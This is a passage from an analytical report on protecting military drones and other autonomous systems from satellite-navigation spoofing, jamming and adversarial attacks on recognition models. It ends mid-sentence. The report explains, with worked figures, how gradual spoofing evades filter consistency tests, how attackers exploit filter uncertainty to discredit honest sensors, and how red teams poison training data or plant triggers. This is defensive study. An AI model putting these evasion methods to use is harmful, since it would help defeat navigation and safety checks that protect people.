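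A simpler arrangement suits drones that fly once. The crew loads the key shortly before take-off into memory that loses its contents without power, and a crash that disconnects the battery erases the key. This causes problems in two situations:

- **A restart in flight.** A loose connector or a microwave pulse can interrupt the power briefly. The drone's computer then starts up without its key and can't load the recognition model.
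- **An intact landing.** If the battery stays connected, so does the key. A timer can erase it after the longest planned flight, though the enemy may get to the drone first.

Erasing the key whenever the drone leaves its planned area would let an enemy disable the drone from a distance by spoofing its position. A device that waits beside a road for a week is even harder to protect, because it has to hold the key the whole time and the enemy can take their time approaching it.

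### One readable drone is enough

If every drone of a type carries the same model, the enemy needs to read only one. Suppose that 2% of lost drones come down in a condition that lets the enemy read them. After 100 losses, the chance that the enemy has read at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Suppose that encryption and anti-tamper measures defeat 95% of those attempts, which cuts the rate to 0.1% per lost drone. The chance of losing the model is then only about 10% after 100 losses. But Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in one month, and after that many losses the chance would be 89%. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats each attempt as independent. An enemy who learns how to defeat the protection once will do better. These measures therefore delay the loss of a mass-produced drone's model by weeks, not years, but they can protect a rarer and more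 expensive system for much longer.

Putting less on board also helps. A drone needs terrain images only for its own route, with some margin for error, and it doesn't need to recognise aircraft if its job is to find trucks. Giving each drone its own radio keys prevents one capture from exposing the others. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would hold back like the wartime reserve modes in US doctrine. Holding a model back prevents the enemy from capturing it before it is used, but also prevents the force from learning beforehand how well it works in combat.

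## Combining defences and keeping them current

An enemy who has studied a captured drone may know its camera, antenna and recognition model well. Other drones of the same type can still detect an attack, because their sensors measure related things and the readings should roughly agree.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

Many navigation programs combine sensors with a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It predicts the drone's position from the previous estimate and the inertial sensors. When a satellite position arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading. If the prediction has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 12 metres and the satellite reading one of 9 metres, the filter moves

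12² / (12² + 9²) = 64%

of the way. It leans towards the satellite reading because that is the more precise of the two.

Before making the correction, the software checks whether the gap between prediction and reading is plausible. It squares the gap and divides by the square of the gap's expected error, here 12² + 9² = 15². Suppose the satellite position suddenly jumps 60 metres away from the prediction. The score is

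60² / 15² = 16

If errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of honest readings score below 6.63, so the software rejects this one and keeps its prediction. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, give 3.841 as the usual limit, which corresponds to 95%. The lower limit catches smaller jumps but rejects one honest reading in 20 instead of one in 100. (Both limits are for a single coordinate. Testing two or three together requires higher ones.)

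### Drift that passes the test

With the 99% limit, any gap below about 39 metres passes. A patient spoofer can keep the gap much smaller than that. In the earlier example of gradual capture, the false position moved one metre every second. If the filter takes one reading per second, each correction removes 64% of the gap before the spoofer adds another metre, so the gap settles at about 1.6 metres and the score at 0.01. After ten minutes the drone is 600 metres off course, yet every reading has stayed far below the limit.

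The software could also average the gaps, since those from genuine signals scatter around zero. But with a standard error of 15 metres, it would take about 600 readings for a steady gap of 1.6 metres to stand out at the 99% level, and by then the ten minutes would have passed. Ordinary inertial drift can also produce a small, steady gap, so even a clear result wouldn't prove an attack.

An independent reference detects the drift much faster. Suppose a camera finds the drone's position by matching the ground to a stored map, and the difference between this position and the satellite one also has a standard error of 15 metres. The one-metre-per-second drift then crosses the limit after 39 seconds and scores 16 after a minute. The comparison works only if the filter hasn't already mixed the two sources and the camera searches a wide enough part of the map, since a search confined to the area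 around the false position would miss the true one.

*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) measured in simulation how much harm a spoofer can do while passing such a test. A trained program had to fly a drone to a goal while avoiding other aircraft. An optimiser searched for false satellite positions that did the most damage with the fewest rejections. Mission success fell from about 98% to 28–29%, and the median collision rate rose from 2% to 70–72%. A second detector, a neural network that looked for odd patterns over a whole flight, flagged only 10–15% of these flights, but nearly all flights under a cruder attack. Panda derived the rejection limit from a worst-case bound on normal errors. This limit is probably more permissive than the usual statistical one, so a stricter test might do better.

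Other signs may reveal the attack. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) reports a method that detected gradual spoofing early, where conventional detectors missed it. The method looks for a lasting change in the flight program's running estimates of how well its actions will turn out.

Drones that fly together can also compare their positions to detect spoofing. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes how this check fails if a spoofer shifts the whole formation by the same amount, because the distances between the drones stay the same. In simulation, eight drones drifted about 10 metres at 20 centimetres per second without setting off any of the autopilots' built-in alarms in 20 runs. Giving four of the drones an independent position reference exposed the shift. Combining those references with the measured distances also located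 the other four drones, with a median error of 0.39 metres.

The reference has to be steadier than the attack, however. Suppose it can itself drift at a rate γ, and the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight. In the worst case the attacker pushes in the direction of that drift. The false shift first cancels the drift and then has to exceed the error that the detector tolerates, so the slowest attack it can catch moves at

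2γ / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 2.7γ

Random noise added another 1.3 centimetres per second in the simulations. With a reference that drifts at 1 centimetre per second, a spoofer could therefore introduce an error that grows at just under 4 centimetres per second without being detected. Over the 60-second attack that Park and Yoo simulated, the error would reach only about 2.4 metres, so the reference still severely limits the damage.

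References that fail together are a bigger problem. With a 10% rate of joint failure, the detection score fell from 1.0 to 0.17. Four drones with map-matching cameras over the same snow-covered field would have a similar weakness.

### Rejecting the honest sensor

The consistency test measures disagreement with the filter's estimate, which may be wrong. If a spoofer has already shifted the estimate 60 metres from the true position, an accurate camera reading scores 16 and the software rejects it.

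Shen and colleagues found this failure in production software from Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car system. The software combines GPS, inertial sensors and a laser scanner whose measurements it matches to a map. The researchers searched for the most damaging false GPS positions over ten-second stretches of a recorded drive. Fusion usually helped a good deal. In 71% of cases, even the worst attack shifted the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, which is too little to take a car off a local road, since that requires about 90.

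But in 14% of the stretches the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. These stretches began when the filter's estimate and the laser scanner's match were both uncertain. The filter then gave more weight to GPS, moved towards the false position and began to reject the laser scanner's readings as outliers. An attacker who waited for such moments could push the car off the road at least 97% of the time on each of six recorded drives, given two minutes and the best settings. With settings that an attacker could work out beforehand, the average success rate was 84%. The tests used recordings, and military drones use different sensors, but many of them rely on the same kind of filter.

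A designer can reduce this risk by comparing sensors directly with one another, and by treating a long run of rejections as a warning that either the rejected sensor or the estimate may be wrong. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a method that continually estimates how trustworthy each source in a network is and gives less trusted sources less influence on the combined picture. The method worked in simulation, but an attacker who controlled most of the sources could presumably use it to discredit an honest one.

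### Optical, radar and signals data

Combining sensors can also help with recognition. In the RAND scenario of surveillance aircraft looking for a hidden object, Zhang and colleagues considered combining optical images, radar images and intercepted transmissions. A printed patch that hides a vehicle from a camera wouldn't hide it from the other two sensors. The researchers concluded that fusion can further reduce the risk from adversarial attacks, but they argued this without building or testing a fusion system.

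The simplest way to combine three sensors is a majority vote. The example below uses invented figures to compare this with reporting a truck whenever any one sensor detects it. Each sensor normally finds 90% of trucks, raises a false alarm on 5% of empty scenes, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Scene | At least two sensors agree | Any one sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | Found 97% of the time | Found 99.9% |
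| Truck hidden from the camera | Found 81% | Found 99% |
| Empty road | False alarm 0.7% | False alarm 14% |
| Decoy that always fools the camera | False alarm 10% | False alarm 100% |

Voting is less easily fooled by decoys than the other rule, but it misses more hidden trucks. An army might reasonably use the more sensitive rule to decide where to look again and the stricter voting rule before an attack.

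Zhang and colleagues used a civilian accident to show that a majority vote among sensors can fail even without an attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The software also changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement, so it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

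Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a running model of every object and adding each new detection to it, whatever its label. A drone that mislabelled a truck as a "building" for half a second would then still track it as the same moving object. Uber made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that the revised software would have prevented the collision.

RAND's argument also relied on adversarial attacks being limited to one type of sensor, which was roughly true in 2022. Li and colleagues describe later work that used a single specially shaped object to attack a car's camera, radar and laser scanner together. This falls far short of hiding a truck from an aircraft, but it shows that different sensors can share a weakness. An enemy can also defeat one of RAND's three sources much more easily by keeping a truck's radio off, which leaves signals intelligence nothing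 to detect.

Fusion can also depend on one sensor much more than its designers intended. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. It simulated eight kinds of interference with the camera, such as blur and a distorting lens, and three with the radar. Moderate camera attacks severely damaged the results even though the radar data were intact, while the radar attacks had smaller effects. Camera images contain far more detail than a car radar's scattered points, and the models had learned to depend on that detail. An enemy may therefore be able to defeat such a system by blinding only the camera.

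The same can happen when an input is missing. In *Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that combine photographs with synthetic aperture radar images, much as in RAND's scenario. Existing models lost a lot of accuracy when one image was unavailable, and filling the gap with an AI reconstruction didn't solve the problem. They got better results by estimating how reliable each part of an image was and giving the doubtful parts less weight. However, they studied missing and degraded images, not deliberate deception, and a well-made decoy may look reliable.

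Buyers can test for this dependence by switching off each sensor in turn, then feeding each one false data. A system that performs worse with radar and a blinded camera than with radar alone needs a way to fall back on the radar.

### Carry on, return control or abort

Software that detects an attack has to respond. A warehouse robot can stand still until somebody arrives, but a crewed aircraft can't, and a military drone that stops may fail its mission. In their white paper, Sofia and colleagues therefore generally prefer that military systems degrade gracefully, which means they keep working with reduced capability.

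They propose fallback behaviour that is cautious by default, stays within limits designers set in advance, and returns control to the operator as soon as the connection or the software's confidence recovers. They also want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail.

In TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*, Andreas Hellander, who runs the military AI company Scaleout, lists four things a drone might do after losing its link: continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. Each can go wrong under attack. Hovering uses up the battery, and if the drone lands, the enemy may capture its model. A spoofed drone that tries to return may fly to the enemy instead, so a safe response must not depend on the sensor that has just failed the test.

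Aborting too readily also helps the enemy, who then only has to set off the alarm to end a mission. False alarms would end missions even without an attack. With one reading per second and the 99% limit, a genuine reading fails about once every 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, requiring three failures in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in a million per reading, or about once in 12 days of flight.

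These are good reasons to keep flying but much weaker ones to keep using force. Nobody can undo a strike the way an analyst can correct a mistaken report. Software also can't reliably measure how badly an attacker has corrupted its data, since a drone can be 600 metres off course with a consistency score of 0.01. Hellander warns that targeting from partial or outdated information is risky, and distinguishes operating without a connection from operating without human authority.

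The choice doesn't have to cover the whole drone at once. A designer can decide separately which functions should continue:

| What has become doubtful | What the drone can still do | What it should give up |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Navigate by map and inertial sensors, and film | Striking at coordinates |
| Target recognition | Fly its route and record video for people to check | Choosing a target or attacking one by itself |
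| Control link | Finish a limited task that a person has approved | Switching to a new target |
| Position and recognition together | Leave the area by a route that needs neither, if it has one | The attack |

If a drone is the only means of stopping a vehicle that is about to fire, aborting the attack may get people on its own side killed. The choice is harder still for a ship defending itself against a missile, because the missile may hit before a person can take back control. Commanders can reduce that problem beforehand by limiting automatic fire to fast objects approaching from a certain direction. No equally simple rule exists for a drone looking for trucks on a public road, where misidentifying a vehicle can lead to an attack on civilians. For such a drone, aborting is the better default when the evidence for its target has become doubtful and nobody can check it.

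Sofia and colleagues write that international humanitarian law requires meaningful human control over the use of force. Governments disagree about whether existing law goes that far. Either way, it is sensible to require, as the white paper does, that operators be able to override or abort an attack in the time available. If a drone requests permission two seconds before impact, over a link with a three-second delay, the operator can't stop it in time.

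### From a missed truck to a new model

Falling back on other sensors gains time, but the original weakness remains until somebody fixes it. Zhang and colleagues compare this task with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. They conclude that speed mattered in three places: noticing that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrawing it, and issuing a replacement. They give rough times for a similar cycle with AI:

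| Step | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Notice and diagnose the attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Distribute the software | Hours |
| Train people in the change | Weeks |

These are judgements, and evidence from Ukraine bounds them only loosely. The Geran's antenna and the V2U's communications equipment each changed within a few months in 2025, but the dates show when new versions appeared, not how long the work took. Both were also hardware changes, and a software fix could be much faster.

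Noticing the attack quickly may matter more than any other step. Suppose the enemy repaints its trucks every 30 days, and an army needs seven days to retrain, test and distribute a model. If the army notices the new paint after two days, it relies on an outdated model for nine of the 30 days. If it notices after two weeks, it does so for 21 days. Halving the time needed to retrain, test and distribute the model would shorten either period by only three and a half days.

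Spot checks can shorten the wait. If 1% of the video clips in which the model found nothing actually contain a truck, an analyst who checks 100 random clips has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Checking 300 raises that to 95%.

The next step is to find out why detections dropped, because retraining won't fix a hardware fault such as a damaged camera cable. The enemy may have repainted its trucks, but it may also have snowed, a lens may be dirty, interference may be corrupting the picture, or the trucks may have left. Engineers need recordings to tell these causes apart, and a drone that explodes on its target without transmitting anything leaves none.

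The army can react before a new model is ready. It can warn operators within hours to ignore the automatic labels on striped vehicles, or switch to a thermal camera. This is like withdrawing a defeated radar device before its replacement is ready.

Hellander describes one way to retrain the model close to the front. Software picks out the images most likely to improve it, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. Engineers then retrain the model on site and test it against a fixed set of examples. Scaleout sells software for this kind of work, so Hellander has an interest in recommending it. The selection step can miss objects covered by a good hiding pattern, because the model may be quite confident that nothing is there. Some of the images to be labelled should therefore be chosen at random.

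### Faults from a hurried update

A recognition model stores what it has learned in a shared set of numerical values, so training it to recognise one thing can change how it classifies others. Training on hundreds of striped trucks may lead it to treat stripes as a sign of a truck and mistake a striped road barrier for one. It may also get worse at finding plain trucks if the new training data contain few of them. Sofia and colleagues therefore want new evidence after every update, retraining or change of sensor.

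A quick test can miss such a fault. Suppose the old model misses 2% of plain trucks and the new one 4%. In a test with 100 trucks, engineers would expect two misses from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 trucks, they would expect 40 and 80, a difference much less likely to be chance. Collecting and labelling 2,000 suitable pictures would delay the test unless the army had prepared them in advance.

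Changing a single setting can also cause problems. After a spoofing attack, an engineer might lower the limit in the consistency test from 6.63 to 3.841. The drone would then reject five times as many genuine readings. If a spoofer had already shifted the drone's estimate, it would also reject accurate camera readings sooner.

Hellander recommends running the new model in shadow mode, in which it processes the same images as the old one but does not affect the drone. Engineers can then examine every case where the two disagree. Shadow mode exposes faults under real conditions, but a small drone may lack the computing power to run both models. In that case, a ground computer can compare them on recorded video.

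Retraining a drone during a mission leaves no time for any of this, and Hellander says it creates serious assurance problems. An enemy could also influence what the drone learns by controlling what it sees.

An army under pressure can still update quickly by giving the new model to a tenth of its drones first. If the update has a fault, most of the force keeps working, and if the old model is nearly useless against the new paint, the army can update the remaining drones sooner. It also needs a quick way to restore the previous version, with signature checks that prevent an enemy from forcing a rollback. The two groups of drones will behave differently for a few days, so operators need to know which model each drone carries.

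## What civilian and military systems face and must withstand

Horowitz's 2018 remark might suggest that civilian systems rarely face hacking and spoofing. Researchers can check this for satellite navigation, at least, because airliners record when they lose the signal.

### GPS losses on airliners

IATA, the main trade body for airlines, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the rate at which their aircraft lost GPS:

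| Year | Losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The latest figure equals one signal loss for every 17 or 18 flights. The share of flights affected is probably smaller, since one aircraft can lose the signal several times and a few losses may come from solar storms or faulty equipment. Even so, losses are not rare. Most of the recent growth came between 2023 and 2024. The rate barely rose in 2025, though late data may still raise that figure.

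Airlines' reports suggest that interference has grown faster than flight data indicates. IATA (2026) counted 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more of spoofing, while the recorded rate of GPS loss rose by 43%. Crews may have become better at recognising interference. But the recordings also miss spoofing when a receiver accepts the false signal, because it hasn't lost GPS. IATA is still developing a way to find spoofing in flight data, so the evidence that spoofing has nearly tripled comes from reports.

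Reports of GPS interference miss most events. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) lists 36,253 reported events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. That is about a sixtieth of the rate of GPS loss that aircraft recorded in those years. India made reporting compulsory in November 2023 but had collected only 1,951 cases two years later, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites industry data with more than 430,000 incidents worldwide in 2024. At IATA's recorded rate of GPS loss, that year's 37.9 million flights would have had about 2.1 million. These totals can be used to compare countries or years only if the same method produced them.

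A global average also doesn't show where the losses happen. If one flight in ten crossed an affected area and all the losses happened there, the rate there would be 571 per 1,000 flights. IATA lists the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East, the Baltic and the Arctic as the main areas, and the airspace around Delhi, Mumbai, Yangon and Cape Town among the newer ones. BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reports hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace. IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a significant increase in interference since September 2025, mainly over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

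Public maps such as GPSJAM give a quicker picture of interference. Barodzka (2026) explains in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* that these maps use the signals aircraft broadcast, which include each aircraft's position and a measure of its accuracy. The map colours an area red when more than 10% of the aircraft there report poor accuracy. The red area shows where the aircraft were, but the jammer may be far away. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a line of sight to transmitters some 400 kilometres away, while a car below it may have no problem at all.

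### Ships that appear on land

Merchant ships also broadcast their positions through a tracking system called AIS, which normally gets each position from a satellite receiver on the ship. If the receiver accepts a false signal, the ship appears in the wrong place to anyone tracking it. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes about 120 vessels that appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi in May, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots but making no progress. Two months earlier, tracking data had shown ships off Ras Al Khaimah sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, but according to Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026), the ships weren't following those tracks.

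Windward, a company that sells maritime intelligence, gives the largest estimate. Its *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* puts the number of jamming events worldwide at 978,000 in the first quarter of 2026, with 98% of them in the Middle East Gulf. Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours of the start of the war with Iran on 28 February, and more than 1,650 on 7 March.

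The company must therefore be counting ships more than once, probably at least six times a day each, because even 1,650 ships affected on every one of the quarter's 90 days would make only 148,500 ship-days. Some captains also distort tracking data by switching AIS off or falsifying it, for example to hide a cargo that breaks sanctions.

The quarter was also exceptional. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre in Bahrain that advises merchant ships, passed on reports of stronger interference in early February. By mid-March it was describing significant jamming and spoofing across the Gulf and its approaches. In April it called the interference sporadic and localised, and in late July it reported that interference was recurring at consistent levels. Ships there have to expect interference, but the March figures are a poor guide to a normal year.

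### Spillover and deliberate attack

IATA calls armed forces the most significant source of deliberate interference that disables civil aviation's satellite navigation. Most of this military interference is probably spillover. A unit that jams GPS to protect a port from drones also jams the airliners overhead, because drones and airliners use the same signals.

It isn't always possible to tell spillover from harassment. In November 2026 interference hit northern Europe several times:

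- **9 November.** Dutch aviation lost GPS, and RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) points to a Russian ship as the likely source.
- **Around 22 November.** Interference spread over the Baltic and Stockholm. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, cites an analyst who traced it to a ship with its tracker off, and a Danish naval officer who mostly blames Russia.
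- **Late November.** A Danish newspaper report, Martinsen (2026), in *140 fly ramt af jamming*, counted 140 affected aircraft between Denmark and Britain, with a Russian warship at the centre of the area.

A warship might jam signals to protect itself from drones, to practise, or to harass its neighbours, and a map of affected aircraft looks the same in all three cases.

A jammer's motive matters less for the immediate effect on a receiver than for whether the backup is attacked too. An airline crew that loses GPS because a military unit is jamming drones can switch to a radio beacon on the ground, which the unit has no reason to jam. But an opponent trying to stop a military drone has good reason to attack its backup as well. Because the jammer isn't trying to defeat them, civilians can have an easier problem than soldiers even when the jamming is equally strong.

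Some attacks do target civilian systems. In 2013 the FCC proposed a fine of nearly $32,000 for a driver who had used a jammer to hide a company truck from its owner and had disturbed a satellite landing aid at Newark airport in the process. Car thieves use a radio attack that resembles meaconing, in which they relay the signal from a key inside the house to the keyless car outside, and the car unlocks as though the key were beside it. Few such attackers would spend six months studying a single navigation receiver.

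### Cones, tape and stickers

There is much less evidence of hostile attacks on the AI in driverless cars and driver assistance systems. Researchers have fooled real cars, but they chose the car and the place and did not intend to hurt anyone. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on the ground and got a Tesla to steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, the security company McAfee stuck a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and an older Tesla read it as 85 and began to speed up.

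The best-known hostile acts against driverless cars were cruder. Some people have smashed or burned the cars. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi makes it stop and wait for help. They did not need to compute a gradient or know anything about the model, and the method worked on two companies' taxis. It exploited the cars' cautious response, much as an enemy could end a drone's mission by triggering its alarm.

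No well-documented case exists of a criminal using an adversarial pattern to crash a driverless car. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since investigators may blame bad software for a crash caused by an altered sign. But few people have a reason to try, because a thief gains nothing from a car that misreads a sign, and someone who wants to cause a crash can drop a stone from a bridge. Attacks on cars' recognition models therefore seem to be rare, unlike attacks on face recognition or phishing filters, where fooling the model brings in money.

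### What civilian users fall back on

Airliners can also navigate with systems that long predate GPS. VOR beacons give the direction to a ground station, DME gives the distance, and ILS guides an aircraft down to the runway. Inertial units need no outside signal. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that GPS receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner's inertial unit drifts by about a mile per hour, so by then it would be half a mile off, which is accurate enough for crossing a country but not for landing in fog.

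Civil aviation also relies heavily on people to cope with interference. Crews compare instruments, and air traffic controllers can watch an aircraft on radar and tell the pilot which way to turn. Katola reports that when interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in one of the November episodes, the aircraft climbed again, switched to another runway and direction, and still landed on time.

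Accident figures don't suggest that interference is bringing down many airliners. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, compared with 1.42 the year before. But with so few accidents, the total varies by about seven from year to year by chance, which would hide two or three accidents that interference had helped cause. Spoofing worries safety specialists more than jamming does. A false position can make the system that warns of high ground sound a "pull up" warning over flat country, or fail to sound one near a mountain.

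These fallbacks also cost money, and authorities have been closing ground beacons as satellite navigation has taken over. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen, who heads operations and safety at IATA, argues for keeping the beacons until something equally robust exists. Careen says GPS losses have risen 60% since 2023, but adds that a disruption doesn't leave an aircraft suddenly unable to navigate safely.

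Ships can navigate by radar, charts and the view from the bridge, and the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) told those near Hormuz to be ready to sail without electronic systems. These alternatives don't always prevent accidents. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed spoofing.

Law enforcement helps against a driver with a cheap jammer but does little against a navy. In October 2025, a year before the November episodes, the assembly of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, condemned Russia for interfering with satellite navigation.

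The most valuable protection for civilian systems may be that they are allowed to stop. A driverless taxi can pull over when its sensor data seems unreliable, a port can close, and an airline can cancel a flight. Small civilian drones also need this option because they carry no crew and usually no receiver for ground beacons. A delivery drone has so few fallbacks that it resembles a military drone more than an airliner does.

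### Standards that leave out the enemy

The two best-known safety standards for car design do not cover deliberate attacks. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. For the worst hazards, the standard sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers calculate the overall rate from the failure rates of the parts.

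ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for such situations and test them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cyberattacks.

Both methods depend on how often a situation occurs in normal traffic, but an attacker can make a rare situation common. It may be acceptable for a model to misread one speed sign in a million because of an odd shadow, but only while nobody knows how to reproduce the shadow with tape.

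ISO/SAE 21434 adds the attacker. It replaces the question of how often something happens with how hard it would be to bring about. One of the scoring methods in its annexes gives points for what an attack demands, and more points mean a less feasible attack. Here is how it might score the design of a printed pattern against one car maker's recognition model:

| What the attack demands | Points |
|---|---|
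| Up to six months of work | 17 |
| An expert | 6 |
| Restricted information about the system | 3 |
| A moderate opportunity to reach the target | 4 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 |
| **Total** | **34** |

An attack that scores 25 points or more counts as having "very low" feasibility, so a manufacturer could reasonably accept the risk if the likely attackers are thieves and vandals. For an army's laboratory, the same attack would be a modest project. It would take one expert, half a year and some equipment to produce a pattern that might work on every drone of a type. An army could use the same scoring method, but it would have to change the thresholds.

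UN Regulation No. 155 requires car makers to run a system for managing cyber risks before they may sell a new type of car in the European Union and many other countries. The threats it lists include false satellite-navigation messages.

Aviation splits the problem differently. The EU requires aircraft designers to protect systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", which covers malware and forged data. But the guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expressly leaves electromagnetic jamming out of that definition. EASA handles jamming through safety bulletins and backup procedures instead. An airliner can therefore meet its security rules in full and still lose GPS over the Baltic, which is tolerable only because the crew has other ways to navigate. (Tests of whether the electronics survive strong radio waves are a separate matter, and airliners do well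 in those.)

The EU's AI Act is the civilian law that comes closest to covering the attacks that matter for a military recognition model. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, and names poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a drone that hunts trucks. It also leaves most of its requirements for cars and aircraft to those industries' own laws, which the EU must later bring into line with the Act, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a driverless truck either.

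### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires tests to give enough confidence that these weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" using realistic countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get operator input before continuing. The directive also calls for protection against tampering and hacking, and for new tests after changes to the system.

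The first version, published in 2012, already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the things that can cause a failure. The list also included degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before it enters service. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked counts as semi-autonomous and is normally exempt from this review, though the testing requirements still apply. A reconnaissance drone that only reports trucks isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even if its reports lead to an attack.

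The directive contains no figure like the car industry's one failure in 100 million hours. Such a figure would be hard to set because a weapon's failure rate depends on the enemy. Without one, the strictness of the test depends on what the testers regard as a realistic countermeasure.

The directive may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. CSIS would like the updated version to cover the software that combines sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Congress may also write the directive's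 principle of human judgement into law through a draft defence bill described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

| Rule | Assumed attacker | Required behaviour | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | None, only faults | Avoid dangerous malfunctions, or reach a safe state | Hazard analysis, tests, calculated failure rates | Mostly the maker, with independent reviews |
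| ISO 21448 (cars) | None, only hard situations and foreseeable misuse | Keep the remaining risk acceptable | Tests of many driving situations | Mostly the maker |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No. 155 (cars) | Anyone for whom an attack is feasible | Manage the risk for the life of the car | Threat analysis, security tests | A government approval authority |
| EU aircraft security rules | Hackers, but not jammers | Keep flying safely | Security assessment and tests | EASA |
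| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Outsiders who exploit weaknesses, including with adversarial examples | Resist manipulation | Technical documentation | The provider, or an outside assessor for some products |
| Directive 3000.09 (US weapons) | Adaptive adversaries | Work as intended, or break off or ask the operator | Realistic tests against countermeasures | Senior officials, for autonomous weapons without an exception |

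The civilian requirements are often more strongly enforced than the military ones, even though the military row appears the most demanding. A car maker that can't satisfy the approval authority can't sell the car. The Pentagon writes its own directive, judges its own tests and can waive the senior review when the need is urgent.

### DARPA's attempt to attack a whole system

Testing a weapon against an adaptive adversary requires a red team, a group that plays the adversary. The Pentagon has used red teams against computer networks for years, but in March 2025 it had no equivalent for AI in the field, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Bastian was presenting a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that would create one.

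According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have shown many attacks on AI since 2014, but mostly in simulation or under controlled conditions, and these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The risk to AI systems on a battlefield is therefore largely unknown. RAND's printed patches, which failed in the Mojave Desert, did not demonstrate an attack in an operational setting. Neither did the paper patches on parked cars, which worked better, because nobody was jamming the drone above them and no operator was watching its video for trouble.

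SABER combines physical attacks, such as patches and decoys, with adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. The red team might break into a sensor to corrupt its images, or put up a pattern where the camera will pass. Bastian's plan lists eight points where an attack could enter, from staged scenes that poison the training data to a trigger placed in front of the finished system. SABER covers only effects on the AI, which excludes jamming that only cuts a drone's control link, so a drone could do well in SABER and still be easy to jam.

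The programme has two targets:

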